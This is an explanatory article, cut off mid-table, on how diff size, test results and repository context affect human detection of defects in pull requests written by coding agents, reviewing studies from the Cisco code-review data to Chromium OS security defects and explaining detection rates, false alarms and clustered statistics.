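# How diff size, test results and repository context affect human review of AI-written code

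## What does a reviewer see, and how do researchers know what was missed?

In code review, developers other than the author check a change to a program before it becomes part of that program. Davila and Nunes (2021) read 139 papers for *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* and describe current code review as a flexible, tool-supported process in which reviewers look at small changes early and often, each at a time of their own choosing, and leave written comments. On platforms such as GitHub, they review pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes submitted for review before they are merged into a project.

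Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human direction. An agent pull request is one whose code was written mainly by a coding agent. Agents produce these quickly. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite a project where one developer, using an agent, took three days to match the number of pull requests they had opened by hand over the three years before. People have not become correspondingly faster at reading code, so it matters what they catch, and how that varies with the length of the change, the test results, how much of the rest of the project they see, and whether they see the agent's own account of its work. This is hard to study because a flaw that a reviewer misses is not recorded at the time.

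### From task to merge

Take an online shop whose invoice page crashes for customers who have never ordered anything. The fault lies in a function that divides a customer's total spending by the number of their orders. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, writes a two-line task and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent finds the function, edits it, runs some tests and opens a pull request. The reviewer will look first at the diff, the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around it:

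```diff
 def average_order(orders):
+    if not orders:
+        return 0
     return sum(orders) / len(orders)

+def test_average_order_empty():
+    assert average_order([]) == 0
```

The plus signs mark new lines. The last two are a test, a small piece of code that runs another piece and checks the result. In the description above the diff, the agent explains that customers without orders now get an average of zero and that a new test covers the case.

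The reviewer can also look at continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each submitted change, which appears on the page as passed or failed. When an agent wrote the change, the result may not be there yet. By default, CI does not run on changes pushed by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, until a person presses a button to allow it. The automated jobs can have access to secrets, so GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the change before pressing. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that, since March 2026, a project's administrators can switch that step off. Some reviewers of Copilot changes may therefore see test results when they start, while others reviewing similar changes do not.

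Everything else is a click or a search away. Repository context means the code, documentation and history outside the diff that a reviewer may need to judge it. In the shop's repository, the store of all its code and past changes, the monthly sales report contains this:

```python
for customer in customers:
    try:
        averages.append(average_order(customer.orders))
    except ZeroDivisionError:
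        continue
```

The report relied on the crash to skip any customer whose average could not be calculated, and now it counts each of them as a zero. With three customers, one averaging 40, one averaging 60 and one who has never ordered, the mean in the report drops from 50 to 33. No test covers the report, so CI passes. This is a silent defect, a flaw that the available tests do not reveal. Nothing in the diff, the description or the test results points to it, so a reviewer who looks only at those three has little reason to object.

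Davila and Nunes list three possible decisions at this point: accept, reject, or send back for rework, which starts another round. AI-written changes go through the same steps as human-written ones. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 327 papers, divides the process into creating the change, assigning reviewers, commenting, revising, approving and merging. GitHub adds one rule for its agent. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve as well. If somebody does, the change is merged and the invoice page works, but the monthly figure is wrong until a person happens to notice.

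### What reviewers mostly find

A typical reviewer of the shop's change would probably leave a comment, but perhaps only to ask for an explanation of the zero or a better name for the test. The best-known evidence for this comes from Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*. They studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. Mäntylä attended the company's review meetings, took notes and recorded the audio, while the students handed in written logs. The company reviews found 388 defects and the student reviews found 371.

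They sorted the findings into functional defects, which may make the system fail when the code runs, and evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects, which did not affect the software's visible behavior. After they removed false positives, the share rose to 77% in the company and 85% among the students. More than half of the company's evolvability defects concerned structure, such as functionality in the wrong place. About a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and roughly a tenth concerned layout.

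The mix of defects a study reports depends a good deal on how it defines "defect". Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the review team agreed was a deviation from quality, including complaints about blank lines, which raises the share of evolvability defects. But they classified a finding as functional when they could not tell whether it affected function, which lowers that share. One of them labelled all the defects, and when the other classified 95 of them from scratch, the two agreed on 82%. Developers had also tested the code before review, so the easiest functional defects were presumably gone. Mäntylä and Lassenius suspect that testing before review explains part of the difference between their figures and those of earlier studies. Agents commonly run tests before they submit code, which may also lower the share of functional defects.

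*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that later work on human reviewers, by Beller and colleagues, also found mostly maintainability issues (75%, with the other 25% functional). An AI reviewer can show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of the reviews written by the tool CodeRabbit concerned function.

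These shares describe what reviewers reported, so they don't measure how well anybody reviews. The 75% would be the same whether the nine industrial reviews found nearly every functional defect in the code or only a few. Mäntylä and Lassenius also quote an older estimate, by Boehm and Basili, that reviews catch 60% of defects. Unlike the 75%, that figure requires some idea of how many defects there were.

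### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that reviewers find. A false alarm is a reviewer's report of a defect that is not there, or the rejection of a correct change. Both need an answer key. (Older studies often report defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed, which is not a detection rate because the number of defects present appears nowhere in it.)

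Suppose a reviewer judges 20 changes, of which 5 are flawed. The reviewer approves 17, and 3 of those are flawed.

| | Flawed changes | Correct changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Rejected | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The reviewer approved 14 correct changes and rejected 2 flawed ones, so 16 of 20 decisions (80%) were right. The detection rate was 40%, because the reviewer caught 2 of the 5 flawed changes. A person who approved all 20 without opening them would have been right 15 times (75%). Overall accuracy mostly reflects how rare flawed changes are, and reading the code led to one more correct decision, because the reviewer caught two flawed changes but also rejected a correct one.

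A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but raises false alarms on all 15 correct changes, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Shen and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call balanced agreement, which is the mean of the share of wrong changes rejected and the share of correct changes accepted. It is about 0.67 for the reviewer in the table (the mean of 2/5 and 14/15) and 0.5 for anyone who approves everything or rejects everything.

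A reviewer's value to the project also depends on the share of incoming changes that are flawed. In the example, 14 of the 17 changes that got through are correct, or 82%, compared with 75% without review. Shen and colleagues did the same calculation for AI reviewers. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, 83.3% are correct before review. With the best of their settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, 91.2% of the changes it accepted would be correct, though it would still let through 45% of the wrong ones. If half of the incoming changes were wrong, only 67.5% of the changes the same reviewer accepted would be correct.

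The table also doesn't show why the reviewer rejected those two flawed changes. If the reviewer rejected one of them only because they disliked a variable name, they found one defect out of five, although the decision was right. Studies that score only approve-or-reject decisions don't distinguish rejecting a change for its defect from rejecting it for another reason, so it is worth checking whether the researchers read the reviewer's comments.

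### Four sources of an answer key

The most direct method is for experimenters to plant defects in a change, so that they know what a reviewer should find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for instance, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a silent defect and sometimes a visible failure. Experimenters can then calculate the exact share of planted defects that reviewers found. Because reviewers can all judge the same change under different conditions, this method is the best suited to showing whether a test result or a longer diff caused a difference in what they found.

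Planting defects makes a study less realistic, because experimenters choose the defects and the detection rate depends on their choice. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) based its planted issues on Mäntylä and Lassenius's categories, and functional defects made up 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones. Reviewers who are good at spotting duplicated code would do well on such a set but might do badly on one made up entirely of logic errors. People are also expensive to recruit. Davila and Nunes found that researchers had mostly evaluated tools for reviewers offline, without human subjects, and many recent planted-defect studies use AI reviewers. The studies with AI reviewers show how the method behaves, but their detection rates are not estimates for people.

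False alarms are also hard to count, because a change without a planted defect may still have something wrong with it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 65 planted defects and 69 control changes with none. Eight AI models, compared as reviewers, caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached review and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. Three of the models made 113 of these false rejections, and in all 113 they judged the change's tests inadequate. Most of the objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code, which suggests that the high false-alarm counts came partly from strict reviewers and partly from flaws in the controls.

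Hidden tests avoid planted flaws by using mistakes that agents made on their own. The reviewer sees the change and perhaps the ordinary tests, while the researchers hold back a stronger set and label as wrong any change that fails it. Shen and colleagues took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the ordinary tests of a public benchmark. They had three Claude models review each one and scored the verdicts against tests that the models never saw. (Two of the three researchers work for a firm whose software puts this kind of AI review in front of every change, which is worth knowing, although they published their data and preregistered the study of the largest model.)

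The researchers rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed eleven. Seven "wrong" changes became correct because the failing test required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. An eighth became correct because the test itself was broken. Three "correct" changes became wrong because the researchers could name an input that the official fix handled and the change did not, though no test covered it. That left 55 wrong and 35 correct. For 32 of the 55, a further check by an AI model suggested that the task may not require what the hidden test demands. No person has repeated that check, so the number is uncertain. Without those 32, the finding that a model accepts fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort was no longer statistically reliable for any of the three models. Still, if a change does everything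 the task asked but fails the hidden test, a reviewer who approves it has arguably missed nothing.

A third source is the project's history. If somebody later fixes a bug, the change that introduced it contained a defect that its reviewers missed in the course of their real work. To find that change, researchers usually use a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. SZZ takes the lines that a bug fix removed and looks up which earlier change added them.

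In the shop example, SZZ could miss the agent's mistake in two ways. Someone who discovers the bad monthly figure might add two lines to the report that skip customers without orders. SZZ then has no removed line to trace, a gap that *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) describes in its study of the Linux kernel. Or the person might replace the old `try` block with a proper check. SZZ would then trace the removed lines to whoever wrote the report, perhaps years earlier, instead of to the agent's pull request. Checking SZZ's results is also hard, because the researchers who judge them are rarely the developers who know the code. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) avoids this problem by using only fixes in which the developer had written down which change caused the bug.

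The other weakness is that later fixes can take a long time to appear. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that developers fixed many faults on the same day or within the same week, but most of the rest lasted much longer, up to months or years. Agent pull requests are recent, so a study that follows them for a few weeks will mainly collect the quick repairs. Bugs that are never fixed don't enter the record at all (*PROBE*, 2026). Later fixes can therefore show that reviewers missed particular defects and, with care, support comparisons between groups of changes whose defects had equal time to surface. They cannot give a detection rate, because the total number of defects is unknown. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looks for follow-up fixes after agent pull requests are merged and has people check the candidates, which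 deals with some of the tracing errors but not the delay before fixes appear.

The most plentiful evidence is the record of how many comments reviewers left, whether they approved and how fast. It covers huge numbers of real pull requests and is good evidence about behaviour. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites work which found that 64.7% of pull requests drew no comment. A lack of comments doesn't show that nobody read the change, because a reviewer who reads a correct ten-line change closely and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment.

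Approvals and rejections are equally ambiguous evidence of whether a reviewer missed or found a defect. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites Peralta and colleagues' finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Maintainers reject working code for many other reasons. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to make programs faster. In its pilot, the researchers confirmed the claimed improvement in a quarter of the rejected changes they re-ran.

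A reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests that each had one known defect. One commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. This result covers one AI product on one benchmark, and the pull requests may contain other defects. But human reviewers who comment mostly on names and structure could also miss bugs while writing comments that authors appreciate.

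### Many judgements, few cases

Even when researchers know every defect, they can overestimate how much evidence they have. Planted-defect studies take a lot of work to build, so they tend to use a handful of changes and collect several judgements on each. Ten reviewers who look at the same four changes produce 40 judgements. If one of the four defects is glaring, all ten reviewers find it, but their ten successes are mostly evidence that this one defect is easy to find. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. By a standard formula, *n* judgements in clusters of *m* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent observations, where ρ measures how alike the judgements within a cluster are. If the judgements within each cluster are always identical, ρ is 1 and the 40 judgements are equivalent to 4.

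Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how this affects a result. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had several set-ups of AI reviewers examine each file three times, for 24 attempts per set-up. One set-up, which went over the code once per attempt, found the planted defect in 14 of the 24 attempts. Another, which went over it twice, found it in 22. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 attempts as independent, gives a p-value of 0.017, below the customary 0.05 threshold for significance. This means that if the set-ups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 17 times in a thousand. The file-by-file results are as follows.

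| File | One pass | Two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |

In most rows, all three attempts gave the same result. Across the four set-ups Kwon compared, 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up scored either none of three or three of three, so repeating an attempt added very little information.

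Kwon therefore redid the test with the file as the unit. If the two set-ups were equally good, the difference in each file could as easily have gone the other way, so the test flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the observed +8. Three files show no difference, so flipping their signs changes nothing. The other five all favour two passes, and flipping some but not all of their signs brings the total closer to zero. Of the 32 ways to assign signs to these five files, only all positive and all negative reach 8 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

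The evidence from a second comparison was weaker. Another two-pass version of Kwon's own pipeline found 18 of 24, against 9 of 24 for a rival tool, with a p-value of 0.019. Seven of the rival's 24 attempts produced no output. With files as the unit of analysis, the p-value rose to 0.109. Correcting for the four such comparisons raises the p-values further, and none is then close to 0.05.

Kwon reports two sets of figures because the analysis changed after Kwon had seen the data. The eight files are Kwon's own work, so they don't represent code in general. The larger p-values don't show that a second pass is useless, because the study was too small to tell. Kwon calculates that eight files give a good chance of detecting a difference only if the better set-up does better on about four files in five, and that detecting smaller effects would take 12 to 25 files. More attempts at the same eight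 files would hardly help.

Judgments in experiments with people are also not independent, because each person judges several changes and several people judge each change. Recruiting more participants makes the result a better guide to other reviewers, but it doesn't make a set of four changes more representative of the pull requests those reviewers will see at work.

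## Do records of real reviews show that larger changes are reviewed worse?

The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time is probably the most repeated rule in code review. It comes from a 2006 analysis by Smart Bear Software (now SmartBear), which sells a code review tool, of how a team at Cisco Systems had used that tool. Reviewers of larger changes reported fewer defects per thousand lines, but this defect density can fall for reasons unrelated to how well people review. Later studies have addressed the question more directly by searching project histories for defects that reviewers missed, although their results depend heavily on how the researchers decide which review missed which defect.

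### The Cisco study

Smart Bear gives a short account of the study in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, before it went into the shared code. They carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The review tool showed the old and new code side by side, let reviewers comment on individual lines, and recorded each review's size, the hours spent and the defects logged.

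Defect density dropped steeply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density also dropped when people read faster, so Smart Bear advised against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and supposed that anyone who reads more than 1,000 isn't really looking at the code. The blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which summarises the chapter on the study in Smart Bear's book, reports that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density. The average Cisco review was far over the size limit, at 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines divided by 2,500 reviews), though a few enormous reviews may account for much of that.

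The advice to stop after an hour has a weaker basis. In the AgileConnection article, Smart Bear derives it from the limits on size and speed, reasoning that if people shouldn't review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, they shouldn't review for more than an hour. But 400 lines an hour is a maximum speed, so 400 lines take at least an hour. Someone who reads 250 lines an hour, well within the advice, needs 96 minutes. The blog post does report a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. In a later book chapter, *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, Smart Bear's founder Jason Cohen takes the limit of 60 to 90 minutes from a study that Dunsmore published in 2000. The limit may well be right, but the Cisco records add little evidence for it.

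Reviewers could log defects in the tool, but Smart Bear did not fully trust those logs. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, it read the discussions in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random, and counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. Clarifying a code comment therefore counts the same as fixing a crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, and 61% of the reviews had none. The defect figures come from only 300 reviews, about 117 of which had any defects, although SmartBear cites all 2,500 when it advertises the study.

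Smart Bear collected the data with its own product, analysed them and published the results in its own book. On the company's website, a Cisco team calls the tool "the best product out there". Smart Bear's commercial interest matters most for another claim from the study, that review with a tool finds as many defects as formal inspection meetings in a fraction of the time. Smart Bear acknowledges in the study that nobody at Cisco ran formal inspections alongside for comparison. The size rule doesn't obviously favour one seller over another, although such a tool makes small, frequent reviews convenient.

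### Why defect density falls

Smart Bear uses defect density, the number of defects found per line of code, to measure how effective a review was. It reasons that if two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects was more effective. This is correct, because both had the same defects to find. But using density to compare reviews of different code only works if all the code had the same number of defects per line before review.

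The relationship is

density found = true density × detection rate

where the true density is the number of defects present per thousand lines. Suppose a reviewer finds 4 of the 5 defects in a 100-line change, which is 40 per thousand lines. The same reviewer then finds 8 defects in an 800-line change, which is 10 per thousand lines. Whether the reviewer did worse depends on how many defects the larger change contained.

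| Change | Defects present | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 5 | 4 | 40 | 80% |
| 800 lines, few defects per line | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| 800 lines, as many defects per line as the small change | 40 | 8 | 10 | 20% |

On a chart of density against size, the two larger changes are the same point.

Larger changes could easily contain fewer actual defects per line. Many are large because somebody renamed a function in 60 places, moved a file or added a long table of test data, and such lines rarely contain mistakes. Smart Bear itself expects at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, so the kind of code under review could alone change the defect density by a factor of two. Cohen also told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that he counts every line, including comments and blank ones.

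In the same interview, Cohen recommends using defect density to find risky code. He says that if a module has a high density, even a small change to it is very likely to introduce a bug. In the Cisco study, however, Smart Bear interpreted high density as a sign of good reviewing. It did not do so consistently, because when reviewers found very few defects in code that developers had annotated beforehand, it concluded that the developers had already removed most of them.

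Small changes also produce extreme defect densities. One misspelt comment amounts to 200 defects per thousand lines in a five-line change, but 1 in a thousand-line change. Even if people reviewed equally well at every size, the highest points on the chart would all be at the small end. This may partly explain Smart Bear's observation that reviews below 200 lines often had several times the average density.

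The figures also seem inconsistent. Density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour. The blog post reports that reading speed showed no clear relation to review size, and that Smart Bear also considered defects per hour constant. If both were true, density could not fall as reviews got larger. "Constant" is probably too strong, because it is based on the finding that 94% of reviews, whatever their size, yielded fewer than 20 defects an hour. Small reviews could still yield 15 an hour and large ones 2.

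The finding on speed is similarly ambiguous. If a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour, the rate Smart Bear tells people to expect, then the defect density is 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour and 25 at 600. If the code is equally flawed, the faster reviewer has missed more defects. But reviewers choose their speed partly based on the code. They skim a list of renamed variables, and they slow down where they have found a problem because writing it up and discussing it takes time.

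Some of the drop in defect density with size probably still reflects worse reviewing. In a white paper, SmartBear describes density as almost zero beyond 400 lines. If reviewers had kept finding the same share of defects, the larger changes at Cisco would have had to contain almost none, even counting awkward names and unclear comments, which is hard to believe of code that people had just written. The rule's specific line limits have weaker support, because the chart doesn't separate worse reviewing from cleaner code at 200 lines, 400 lines or any other size.

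### The 70 to 90% claim and other published limits

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, a page that ends with an offer of a free trial, says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90% of the defects. The page gives no source for this rate. The Cisco team recorded the defects that reviewers found but, as far as either account of the study shows, did not estimate how many they missed, which a detection rate would require.

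Such a figure could come from planted defects. An easier method is to have two people review the same code separately and compare what they find. Suppose one finds 8 defects, the other finds 6, and 4 defects are on both lists. The second reviewer then found half of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defects, the code contained 12, and the two together found 10 of them, or 83%. But some defects are harder to find than others, and the method doesn't fully account for subtle ones that both reviewers miss, so it tends to make reviewers look better than they are. Boehm and Basili's older estimate of 60% is already below SmartBear's range.

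Atlassian's *code review best practices* repeats the limit of 200 to 400 lines, attributing it to Cisco, and adds that reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines, a claim that appears in neither account of the study. The online teaching text *Modern Code Review* supports the limit with a newer result, credited to Mariotto and colleagues (2025), that reviewers of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects found 66% to 75% of all detected defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. If that summary is accurate, the result still doesn't support the limit by itself, because a size band that contains 70% of the reviewed code would contain about 70% of the detected defects even if people reviewed equally well at every size.

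Some developers want much smaller changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) finds very little quantitative guidance on size. Its researchers had worked on projects that required splitting any change of more than 20 to 30 lines, and they quote a developer from another survey who felt unable to review more than 50 lines well. The limits people work with therefore range from 20 to 400 lines, and the strictest come from experience and personal tolerance.

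The research behind the advice to keep changes small often concerns speed rather than missed defects. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) notes that companies and open-source projects generally recommend "small" pull requests, and it cites GitHub studies in which shorter ones were reviewed sooner. The evidence on speed is mixed, however. A study of 97,463 pull requests in 30 projects suggested a relationship between the number of modified lines and how long a pull request stayed open, but it could not establish that more lines meant a longer wait.

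### Comments on larger changes

Studies that count comments seem to disagree about the effect of size, mainly because they divide the counts by different things. When comments are counted per change, larger changes get more. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* cites earlier work which found that large patches received more comments and went through more rounds of review than small ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Beller and colleagues (2014), who found in one open-source project that tasks involving more files and more code led to more changes during review.

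Large changes look worse when reviews are judged by the share of comments that are useful. In a 2015 study at Microsoft, also cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Bosu and colleagues found that this share fell as the number of changed files rose, though the decrease only became noticeable in reviews with 20 or more files. The number of useful comments can still rise while their share falls. If 7 of 10 comments on a small change are useful and 15 of 30 on a large one, the share drops from 70% to 50%, but the author of the large change receives more than twice as many useful comments. Neither the share nor the number accounts for problems that nobody commented on.

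Reviews also differ in more than size. Kononenko and colleagues (2015) studied Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that review quality was associated with reviewers' workload and experience and with participation in the review. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found more defects after release where fewer changes had been reviewed. If busy reviewers also tend to get the largest changes, a comparison by size alone will attribute some of the effect of workload to size. All of these studies concern changes written by people.

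### Later bug fixes in 182 projects

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, judged reviews by later bug fixes instead of comments. They collected merged pull requests from 182 GitHub projects, 133 run by the Apache Software Foundation and 49 popular projects from elsewhere. After they dropped unreviewed pull requests and those that changed only one file, 330,343 remained. They mainly studied the order of files, since GitHub lists changed files alphabetically and reviewers may tire before the end of the list.

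To decide whether reviewers had missed a bug, they followed each file to the next pull request that changed it. They labelled the file in the earlier pull request as buggy if the next one included a commit (a saved set of edits) that changed the file and had a message containing "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" or "fail". They excluded messages that also mentioned refactoring or documentation. If no commit met these criteria, they labelled the file as clean.

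By this measure, the rate of later bugs was high for both small and large pull requests and lower in between. It was above 60% for files in pull requests that changed two or three files, 35.1% at exactly ten files, and above 59% for pull requests of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change gives reviewers too little context and a very large one tires them. They advise against treating ten files as a target.

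The dip is probably narrower than this account implies. The published chi-squared statistic, which measures how much the rates differ between sizes, is 6,822 for 756,814 files. Dividing 6,822 by 756,814 and multiplying by 0.575 × 0.425 (from the overall rate of 57.5%) gives about 0.0022, the average squared gap between the rate for a file's size group and the overall rate. Files at 35.1% have a squared gap of 0.050, so they could make up at most 4.4% of the total, even if all other sizes had the same rate. The remaining files would then average about 58.5%, close to the rates at both ends of the size range. The rate therefore seems nearly flat apart from a narrow dip, which fatigue and lack of context are unlikely to cause. A run of automated updates that each touched ten files might cause it, as might an error in the data, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

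The overall rate of 57.5% is a bigger problem, because it covers only the 756,814 files that a later pull request changed again. The published size categories add up to at least 1.7 million changed files in the 330,343 pull requests, so the analysis leaves out more than half of them, presumably in most cases because nobody changed them afterwards. The 57.5% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the next change to a file is a bug fix than of how often reviewers missed a bug. In a busy project, bug fixes could make up a high share of those next changes even if reviewers were excellent.

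The shop example from the previous section shows how the labels can be wrong. If the next person to edit the file with `average_order` repairs an old rounding error elsewhere in it and writes "fix rounding", the agent's file counts as buggy because of a bug the agent didn't introduce. When somebody later corrects the monthly report, the label misses the agent's pull request. SZZ could miss it too, but SZZ traces particular lines, whereas this measure traces only the file. Rahman and colleagues had 384 commit messages checked by two experienced developers, who agreed with the labels in 97% and 99% of cases. That check shows that the keywords find bug fixes, but not that the earlier change caused the bugs. The researchers call the label a proxy and don't claim that a particular review missed a particular defect.

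If these errors were random, they would make real differences look smaller, so the true effect of size could be larger than the study shows. But they may not be random. Developers often fix bugs with small pull requests, and a file that has just needed one fix may soon need another. The high rate after two-file and three-file changes could simply reflect which files people make small changes to. The analysis doesn't control for how often a file changes or how complex it is, both of which predict bugs regardless of review.

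The effect of position was small. The rate rose from 56.7% for the first file in a list to 61.5% for the thirtieth, and the average position was 8.95 for buggy files and 8.58 for clean ones. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so pull request size may explain part of that rise. In an earlier survey by the same team, 57.6% of developers said they don't read files in the listed order. An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is better evidence that reviewers miss more in files further down the list.

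The figures on comments are more dependable because the researchers could count comments directly. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reductions multiply, so ten additional files go with odds about 60% lower. If a file in a two-file pull request had a 30% chance of a comment, a similar file in a twelve-file pull request would have about a 15% chance.

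Coverage per file is thinner in the larger pull request, but reviewers don't comment less overall. In the example, they would comment on an average of 0.6 files in the small pull request and about 1.8 in the large one, which agrees with the studies that found more comments on larger changes. Whether the thinner coverage is a loss depends on what the additional files contain. If they all repeat the same version number update, for example, reviewers have little to say about them.

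Files labelled buggy were also slightly more likely to have received a comment, with 17% higher odds after adjusting for size. Rahman and colleagues call this a gap between attention and effectiveness. The same pattern would be expected if difficult files both attract more comments and need more fixes later, even if those comments prevented many other bugs.

### Missed security defects in Chromium OS

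In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They avoided the problem of unknown defects by studying only changes with a known defect. They used a case-control design, borrowed from medicine, where researchers start from people with and without a disease and look back for differences.

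To find the defects that reviewers caught, the researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 words such as "overflow" and "race", which gave 7,572 comments. Two researchers read these and identified 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a real security problem and the author had acknowledged it or made the recommended change. To find the defects that reviewers missed, they traced 239 security defects that developers had later fixed back to the changes that caused them. They used a modified version of the SZZ algorithm, which also handles fixes that only add lines, by looking up the changes that wrote the lines just before and after the addition. After checking the results by hand, they had 374 changes that reviewers had approved with a security defect in them.

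In the model fitted to these 890 reviews, the number of directories (folders of files) that a change touched explained more of the difference between caught and missed defects than any other attribute. The odds ratio for directories was 0.76. If that ratio held for every added directory, and a reviewer had a 50% chance of catching a defect in a change to one directory, the chance would be about 43% with two directories and 25% with five. The model allowed the relationship to curve, so a single ratio simplifies it.

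The counts of 516 and 374 can't be turned into a detection rate of 58%, because each depends on how the researchers searched. An odds ratio can still be valid with this kind of sampling, but only if the search was no more likely to pick up large changes in one group than in the other. The tracing step makes that doubtful. Where several earlier changes had contributed to the faulty code, the method picked those responsible for the most lines until it had accounted for at least 80% of the lines. This favours large changes, and it applies only to the missed defects. The manual check may have corrected some of this bias.

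The two groups also contained different kinds of defects. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reviewer can spot in a single line. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 8 of 66 access control faults. The model of review attributes did not include the type of defect. If access control faults mostly arrive with large new features, some of the apparent effect of size is due to the type of defect.

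Even with these weaknesses, the Chromium OS study is better evidence on missed defects than the Cisco chart or the count of later fixes, because every change in it contained a known security defect and the researchers examined the cases by hand. Like Rahman and colleagues, they found that comments are a poor sign of a successful review, since reviews with more comments on a file were slightly less likely to have caught the defect. Reviews that took longer were slightly more likely to have caught it, although their length reflects elapsed days more than time spent reading.

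The study also can't show which aspect of larger changes causes trouble. The numbers of directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues used only the number of directories to represent all three. A reviewer who missed a defect in a change to five directories may have had too much to read, or may have had to work out how five parts of the system fit together.

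## What makes a change harder to check: its length, its spread or its complexity?

Experimenters choose the code that reviewers see and the defects it contains, so they have a better chance than the Chromium OS researchers of finding out why reviewers miss more defects in larger changes. Reviewers of a large change might spend too little time on each line, lose track of how distant pieces of code fit together, tire before the end, or fail to follow the logic, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

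| If reviewers miss defects because | they should find more when |
|---|---|
| they spend too little time on each line | they take longer over the same change |
| they have to remember distant pieces of code | related pieces appear side by side |
| their attention fades | the faulty file comes earlier in the list |
| the logic is hard to follow | somebody simplifies the code without shortening it |

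### The same kind of mistake in a small and a large change

The most direct evidence on size comes from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). They had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. A web page showed the old and new code side by side. The code already had a few real defects, and the researchers planted more.

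Everyone first reviewed a small change that lets users rearrange columns in the editor's file browser, then two larger changes in random order. Change A replaces an old way of running background tasks with a newer one and is mostly moved code. Change B extends the search feature and is more complex.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
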